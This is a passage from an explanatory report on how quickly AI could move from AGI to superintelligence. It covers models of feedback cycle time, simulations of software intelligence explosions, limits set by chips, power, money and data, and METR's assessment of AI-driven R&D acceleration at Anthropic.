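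The figure of 4.5 months could instead be too long, because it describes a period when people still did much of the research. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, Chan and colleagues' nine doublings would take about two months, and the ninth would take two days. But AIs doing the research can benefit from an improvement only once it is in the system they run on. If putting it there takes three months, two-day doublings are impossible.

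### Why cycle time matters

Cycle time is how long an improvement takes to increase research ability. The growth equation treats it as zero, so every gain speeds up research immediately. Ord compares real feedback to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound must travel back to the microphone before it gets louder again, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second and a smooth curve describes the result well enough, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

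Ord therefore models progress as a series of rounds. Round *n* takes a time *T*ₙ and adds Δ*A*ₙ to the system's ability. He proves that ability becomes infinite in a finite time if, and only if,

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite.

The condition on time is harder to meet. Cycle times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on satisfy it because they add up to 2. Cycle times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink toward zero, but too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. If cycle time has any minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so no finite gain per round can make ability infinite in that time.

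Ord takes his simplest example from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI takes over the work of keeping this up. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

at which point computers would be infinitely fast. In reality each generation of chips has needed more labour and money than the last, and nobody can build a chip factory in an afternoon. If no doubling could take less than three months, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years. They would then become 16 times as fast every year. Without any feedback, they would be only four times as fast after four years.

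We can't infer much about how fast growth is over a few years from whether it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord contrasts two imaginary loops. The first multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A* in every round, with cycle times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The second adds only 1/*n* to ability in round *n*, but its cycle times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01. If both start at an ability of 1 and their first round takes a year, the first loop increases its ability more than 2,000-fold in under two years. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time, but it takes about a century.

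Ord thinks cycle time probably has a minimum. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, improving a model's main training takes months, and developing a new way to print circuits on chips takes decades. The fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the slower parts stay the same. The explosion might therefore happen in phases. Growth would speed up while AI took over the research and cycles became shorter. It would then continue at a constant but very high rate once cycles reached their minimum length, and level off as the system approached its limits.

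The transition could be fast even if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time. If each round took one month and doubled software quality, a year would bring a 4,096-fold improvement.

### A model of the interval

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes cycle time in a model that produces an explicit interval between AGI and ASI. Its central equation is

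d*x*/d*t* = *b* × *f*(*x*) × e^Φ

where *x* is research capability on a logarithmic scale and *b* is the baseline pace of research. The function *f*(*x*) shows how productive research remains as capability rises and the easy ideas run out. Φ is the boost from AI, which depends on capability as it was one cycle time earlier. Four quantities control the feedback:

- Recursive gain, *a*, is how strongly a small rise in capability could increase research productivity.
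- Operational closure, χ, is the share of that potential increase that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises. It is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, which economists also call σ.
- Delay, τ, is the cycle time.

The first three combine into a reproduction number, by analogy with the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic:

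*R* = χ*a*/σ

Suppose an improvement could make research 20% more productive, half of this benefit survives the development process, and the improvement makes further progress 5% harder. Then *R* is 2. When *R* is above 1, an extra gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next cycle. When *R* is below 1, the extra gains shrink from cycle to cycle. A process that includes people can have a high χ if they test and adopt AI's ideas efficiently, while fully autonomous agents can have a low χ if most of their work fails its tests.

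The delay does not affect whether *R* exceeds 1, but it limits how quickly an extra gain can grow. Burtsev shows that for any *R* above 1 the maximum growth rate is

ln(*R*)/τ

With an *R* of 2 and a delay of half a year, the growth rate can be at most 1.39 per year, which means doubling every six months. More researchers or chips could bring growth closer to this limit but not past it. Either halving the delay or raising *R* to 4 would allow a doubling every three months. With an *R* of only 1.1, a doubling would take at least 3.6 years, so the feedback could become self-sustaining long before anyone noticed. The limit applies to the extra gain, not to overall capability, which baseline research also raises.

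Burtsev then simulates five scenarios that differ only in the recursive gain. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. The delay is half a year, and χ rises from one half today to almost 1. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
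|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-sustaining | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the interval substantially even when it is too weak to sustain itself. In the smooth-scaling scenario, *R* never comes close to 1, yet the interval is 19 years shorter than without feedback. Feedback also changes the interval more than it changes the date of AGI. The weakly self-sustaining and temporary takeoff scenarios reach AGI less than five years apart, but the intervals that follow differ by nine years.

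In the fastest scenario, ASI arrives 0.45 years after AGI, which is less than the half-year delay before an improvement in AI increases research ability. The feedback that takes the system from AGI to ASI therefore comes from AI that was not yet AGI. A government that waited for AGI would act after most of the acceleration had already happened.

These intervals are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev says that no direct measurements exist for the recursive gain, the way closure changes, or the hardening of research, and chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The capability levels set for AGI and ASI are just as arbitrary, and they strongly affect the interval. Without feedback, the model takes 24*x*/(1 − *x*) years to reach capability *x*. Moving ASI from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the 72-year interval to 32 years, and moving it to 0.9 would lengthen it to 192. The table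 shows how sensitive the interval is to the strength of feedback, but not which row is closest to reality.

The interval also depends on the number of developers and how much they share. In another set of simulations, three actors each have an *R* below 1 but share improvements so freely that the group's *R* is above 1. Starting from the weakly self-sustaining scenario, with 20% less research effort, they go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Closed laboratories that share little take 6.1 years. Rival blocs that put in 20% more effort but need a year to absorb each other's advances reach AGI before either group, then take about four and a half years to reach ASI. The numbers are again illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, so measuring feedback inside each company separately could miss an acceleration across the industry.

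### The odds of several years' progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to use realistic values, and to show how uncertain those values are, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. The supply of chips stays fixed. Each run of the simulation draws four values at random from these ranges:

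| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most of their methods for estimating the immediate speedup, including surveys of AI researchers, gave estimates between 10 and 28. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. Here *p* accounts for both the losses from parallel work and the limits of a fixed supply of experiments. A value of 0.3 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23%.

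After each doubling of software quality, the time needed for the next one is multiplied by

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

At the median values this is 0.97, so progress accelerates only slightly. The simulation also lowers *r* steadily to zero at the limits of what software can do, so a median run accelerates for only the first sixth of the way and then slows down. Most of its speed comes from the immediate jump when automation arrives. Software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, so software progress at eight times the usual rate would deliver four years of overall progress in one year, without further acceleration.

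The simulation gave these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual increase in AI's contribution, starting with software that was further from its limits. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 32%. They think thirty years' progress in one year would probably require a completely new approach to AI.

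These probabilities are for fast progress, not for reaching ASI. Three years of progress at the recent rate would increase effective compute about a thousandfold. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden expect that if AI already matched the best human researchers, a similar advance would make it significantly superhuman in many broad fields. They also cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers to 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. These AIs' lead over the best human expert would be three times that expert's lead over a median one.

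A workforce like that would probably outperform large human organisations at research. But Genewein and colleagues describe ASI as a general intelligence that surpasses such organisations, so a workforce that led only in research might not qualify. If six years of progress were enough to reach ASI, the chance of making that progress in a year would be between 20% and 60% in the simulation.

Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. They are least sure about how much room software has to improve. They hold the number of chips constant, so progress would be faster than they estimate if a developer keeps buying more. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system or check its safety, so progress would be slower than they estimate for a cautious developer.

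Like most models of this kind, the simulation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell shows that the effect of such a limit depends on how fast better coordination tools raise it. If they raise it as fast as the AI workforce grows, the explosion proceeds as the standard models predict. If they raise it more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they raise it only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but does not keep accelerating it. Nobody has measured which case is closest to reality.

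The models also measure from different starting points. Davidson and Houlden start from the full automation of AI research, which could come before AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates dates for full automation of coding and for ASI. If AI research is automated a year before AGI, some of the fastest progress will be over by the time AGI arrives, so the interval between AGI and ASI will be shorter than the whole intelligence explosion.

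### How short training runs could become

Training is the longest step in many cycles. According to Epoch AI, training runs for frontier language models have become about 40% longer each year since 2020, whereas a fast transition would need them to become shorter. But Epoch AI expects this trend to end around 2027, when runs last about nine months, and its reasoning suggests that runs would become shorter if research sped up.

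A developer that starts training later can use better algorithms and chips. If these make training more efficient at a continuous rate *g*, the run that achieves the most by any given date lasts 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. At those rates, the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, it would fall to about six weeks.

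With the same chips and software, a shorter training run does less computing and produces a less capable model. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson estimates how much this would slow acceleration. His best guess is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To keep up, training also has to take half as long, which requires one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger when acceleration is very fast. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

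This estimate assumes that training runs become shorter gradually, as AI takes over more of the research. If full automation came suddenly, the first run might still take about three months. Davidson explored this case with a simple spreadsheet in which software initially doubles about every month and half of the computing power goes to continually retraining the model. The results show how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the model:

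| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson regards the bottom row as extreme. He concludes that an explosion would probably take more than ten months if training runs initially took about 100 days, and more than seven months if they initially took 30. Real software would reach its limits before the point where the model treats it as infinitely good, and ASI might arrive even earlier, so these figures are not minimum times for the transition. They do show that retraining could double or triple the length of the transition if the first runs were long.

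Both calculations assume that the developer can shorten a training run by as much as it likes. Trammell points out that some computations in training have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a developer run more experiments in parallel, but only faster chips or new training methods can shorten this wait. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if developers cannot divide the computation among enough chips.

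A developer could avoid full retraining for a while by improving the scaffold, making the model run more efficiently, or training an existing model further. Davidson thinks these methods might allow a very fast takeoff, and the "no retraining" column shows how fast it would be if they worked as well as training new models. That is doubtful because, as Ord argues, changes around a fixed model probably stop yielding gains at some point. A transition of a few months would therefore require either training runs that already took only weeks when AI took over the research, or unusually large gains from existing models.

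Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for a model's main training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. If those times fell from months to weeks, governments would know that new generations of AI could soon arrive much faster, perhaps before the speedup was visible in the new models.

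## Would chips, power, money or data hold the process back?

Models of a software-only explosion hold the number of chips fixed. In practice, developers keep buying chips, partly with the money customers pay to use their AI. The extra computing power goes into a better AI model, which earns more.

This resource loop already accounts for much of AI's growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these rates give their figure of roughly tenfold growth a year in effective compute. If spending levelled off and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three.

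The loop would be slow if companies had to earn the money for chips before ordering them. Investors speed it up by paying in advance for data centres that may not earn anything for years, so its pace depends on investors' confidence as well as on what AI can do.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that differ in what AI improves. In the software loop, AI takes over the work of AI researchers. In the chip-technology loop, AI also does the research of chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips' circuits, so existing factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, so the number of chips grows too.

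| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. It calls its estimates very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The figure for production is high because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Output therefore keeps pace with input, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. This requires robots that can do every job in the supply chain, and robotics has progressed more slowly than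 most of AI.

A loop that starts slowly can still end fast if it accelerates and has far to go. Suppose that AI-run factories take two years to double the stock of chips, and that each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Growing 100,000-fold would take about 17 doublings and just under ten years, but the last doubling would take only three weeks. Forethought notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, which shows that matter can copy complex machinery quickly. This is weak evidence about chip factories, since a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

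Forethought finds three paths plausible. On the gradual path, progress accelerates only when all the feedback loops work together, starting from about the pace of 2020–2024. On the bumpy path, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, and hardware then limits further progress. On the rapid path, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before the software gains run out. On the gradual path, institutions would have years to watch the factories being built. On the bumpy path, the time between AGI and ASI depends on whether a thousandfold gain is enough to reach ASI.

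### Money

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $3.5 trillion a year. The major model providers' revenue is rising faster, though from a much lower base. They reported a fivefold increase in a year, according to Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA). Spencer and Singh also judge that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets.

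Meta spent more cash than it generated in the third quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), and its shares fell 7% in a day even though its earnings had beaten forecasts. Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, so it is not about to run out. The greater danger to the resource loop is that investors will refuse to finance the next round of growth.

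If investors pulled back, companies would order fewer chips, but the chips already installed would keep working. A financial slump is therefore more likely to postpone AGI than to interrupt a transition from AGI to superintelligence that has already begun. Clear signs that AI was accelerating its own development might also bring investors back.

### Memory chips

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This memory has become a large part of the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

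Manufacturers cannot keep up with demand for memory chips. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung: memory shortage to worsen in 2027*). SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, thinks it could last through 2030. Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

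Both companies benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because that belief encourages them to sign long contracts at high prices. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that some investors instead fear record investment will lead to oversupply. SK Hynix's shares have lost about half their value since the middle of the year. But the long contracts are good evidence that large buyers expect to need the chips.

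New factories will not quickly ease a chip shortage. Expanding a chip factory takes three years or more, according to the research firm TechInsights, cited in a Korean news report by Park (2026). SK Hynix's plant in Indiana, which will assemble high-bandwidth memory, should open its cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and reach volume production a year later, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). If AGI arrived in 2027, a factory ordered in response would produce no chips until about 2030.

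### Electric power

A developer can build a data centre in about a year, but new power infrastructure could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. The median US power plant that began operating in 2025 had requested its grid connection five years earlier. AI companies typically ask for a gigawatt, enough for 750,000 homes, within two years. An insurance executive quoted in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) predicts that 50–60% of data-centre projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for. Local opposition and shortages of skilled workers add to the delays, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

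Developers can avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually from gas. Forecasters disagree widely about how much this will help. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and estimate that the market for generating equipment could exceed 50 gigawatts a year by 2029. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas to supply only 15–27 gigawatts in total by 2030. They calculate that a site has to build 30–70% more generating capacity than it would otherwise need, because the power must be reliable and AI workloads fluctuate sharply. Only about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building.

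Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reply that newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells have made the turbine shortage far easier to overcome than many people feared. Their forecast assumes that supply will keep expanding, whereas the IEA gives more weight to the projects that have not started construction.

Power shortages have not stopped the build-out so far. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. But the agency thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections make the most aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely, and it sees more room for faster growth after 2030.

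### Limits that bind within months

Over a few months, the hardware developers already have matters much more than how fast they add to it. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would double it in six months. If shortages cut growth to twofold a year, capacity would still rise by 41% in six months, ending about 30% lower than without the shortages. Over four years, capacity would grow 16-fold at the slower rate, compared with 256-fold at the faster one. Slow factories and grid connections are therefore a strong obstacle to a transition that needs years of scaling, but a weak one to a transition that takes months and comes from better software.

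A developer can also move chips between uses much faster than it can buy them. Genewein and colleagues think a developer could probably run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. The leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they could rent or buy capacity from others. But a company that moved chips from serving customers to research would lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips, and a fixed supply of chips would still limit how many experiments its researchers could run.

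### Spare hardware at the time of AGI

Burtsev extends his model of self-improvement to cover this limit. In the main model, hardware always grows as fast as the software requires. In the extension, a system can reach a given level of capability only once there are enough chips and power to run it. Spare hardware, *F*, is the capacity available when the software is ready for AGI, divided by the capacity AGI needs. If ASI needs *Q* times as much as AGI, and capacity grows at a continuous rate *g*, his formulas imply that hardware sufficient for ASI arrives

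ln(*Q*/*F*)/*g*

years after AGI, provided that *F* is between 1 and *Q*. The interval between AGI and ASI is whichever is longer, this wait or the time the software needs.

Burtsev sets *Q* at 100 and *g* at 0.25, which means growth of about 28% a year. He applies the limit to his weakly self-sustaining scenario, in which the software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. If *F* is 8, the hardware is ready after 10.1 years and causes no delay. If *F* is 2, the hardware takes 15.6 years, which adds almost four years to the interval. If *F* is 0.75, the shortage postpones AGI by more than a year, and ASI arrives 18.4 years after AGI.

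These values are illustrative, and 28% a year is far below the recent growth of the leading laboratories. The same formula gives much shorter waits at their rate:

| Spare hardware at AGI, *F* | Years until hardware could support ASI, at 28% growth a year | Years until hardware could support ASI, at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
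| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Even with fourfold growth, a six-month transition would require 50 times as much hardware as the first AGI needed. Better software could reduce that requirement by bringing the computing power needed for ASI below 100 times that needed for AGI. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would let the same chips do 100,000 times as much useful training. So existing hardware may well be enough in principle, but only if AI researchers can find such large efficiency gains within months.

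The formula also implies that a shortage before AGI could matter more than one afterwards. If scarce memory and power kept developers from building extra capacity in advance, the first AGI might need most of their chips. If instead algorithms improved late, after years of construction, developers would already have a large stock of hardware to run them on.

### Whether developers can make or buy enough data

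Some data is harder to get than chips because it doesn't exist yet. The supply of new human writing grows more slowly than the models that train on it. Developers can supplement it with AI-written text, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models stop improving, or get worse, when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid this by using computing power to produce better answers and keeping only the good ones, as AlphaZero did with its own search, but this works best where a program can check the answer.

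Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data would still slow an intelligence explosion. He says AI research draws on many skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing good experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks that AI developers would need months of recordings to begin with, that their first attempt to train on them would fail, and that small setbacks like these could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

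Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments in which AI models learn by trial and error. He told the publication Transformer that environments for teaching models to resist malicious instructions require specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of good ones is limited.

Davidson expects AI to overcome the problem by learning more from less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. If automated researchers found a method that worked across many digital tasks, they might need only a small amount of human data to confirm that it worked elsewhere. Developers also spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and some estimates suggest they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data.

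The driving example is less encouraging than it looks, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Davidson's reply also depends on an invention that nobody has made, and Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding new paradigms. Money helps most where experts can write down what they know or a program can check the result, and much less where feedback is slow.

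Reed's argument is weaker for the software loop than for the other two. AI laboratories can record their own researchers at work and test most ideas on a computer, whereas chip researchers work for other companies and tend to pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice. An AI that can do all AI research must already have the necessary skills, so much of the delay Reed describes would come before full automation and might also postpone AGI. After that point, a lack of data would mainly hold back fields in which AI was still weak. That could considerably delay ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because their definition covers virtually every domain.

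### Experiments in the physical world

AI can propose a new material or drug in seconds, but testing it still means waiting for chemical reactions, cell growth or clinical trials. Simulation can replace some of these experiments. Genewein and colleagues doubt that it can replace them all, because nobody can simulate a new organism or long-term weather precisely enough. Learning in the real world can also be slow. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play to master chess, but driverless cars have taken decades to develop, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can test each version on the road.

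These delays affect the three loops differently. Software research needs few physical experiments, but chip research needs many because engineers have to make a new device before they can measure it.

The pace of physical experiments could also limit how quickly ASI develops new scientific concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If today's models can only recombine human concepts, going far beyond human science would require AI to form new concepts from observation and test them at the speed of physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and they add that large groups of AGIs might outperform human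 organisations even if no single system could invent such concepts.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects rapid progress from AI but agrees that some experiments have to run one after another. A superintelligent AI might still have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. Such a wait would delay the benefits of superintelligence but not its arrival, and governments would have no extra time to prepare for risks that don't depend on long experiments, such as automated cyberattacks.

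## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

"Speed-up" can mean two things. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they used to. Acceleration is usually much smaller than uplift, because a researcher who works faster still has to wait for experiments and training runs. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about twelvefold, while outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

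### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

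Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They added that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Acceleration since October 2025 |
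|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. The index also relies on an assumption about how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The harder the hardest tasks are assumed to be compared with the rest, the more progress solving them counts as. Changing this assumption moves the estimate from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

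METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison would understate its progress. Anthropic also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, so part of the acceleration may be a return to a normal pace.

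### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

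The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the first speedup, in late 2025. Even in October, AI could not make major contributions without human help to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

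Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

### Anthropic's public and private estimates

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April it said that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. There Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the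 indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator who relied on the public version in August would have had little reason to suspect that they had.

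METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence about the model.

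By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the threshold has already been met. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's central estimate is close enough to 2 that whether the threshold has been met depends on which earlier period is the baseline.

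### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

The first step separates software from hardware, because effective compute grows through both and AI has so far sped up only the software. If software supplied a share *s* of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, an overall acceleration of *a* requires software progress to go

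*m* = 1 + (*a* − 1)/*s*

times as fast as before. When *a* is 2, *m* is 3 if software supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. These values match the range of 2.5 to 3 that Cotra considers reasonable. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she accounts for experiments by assuming Cobb-Douglas production in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. If experiment compute grows as before, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes an uplift of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²).

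Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so an uplift that doubled the pace last year would not keep it doubled this year. Because researchers have been working at the faster pace for months, she raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

Cotra means a tenfold increase in speed, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

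The required uplift depends heavily on how much progress has accelerated. Her first two steps give these values:

| Acceleration of overall progress | Uplift needed if software supplied two thirds of past progress | Uplift needed if software supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

If METR's figure for all developers is the right one, researchers need to be only about three times as fast. The required speedup is larger if labour and experiment compute are complements, and smaller if they are good substitutes.

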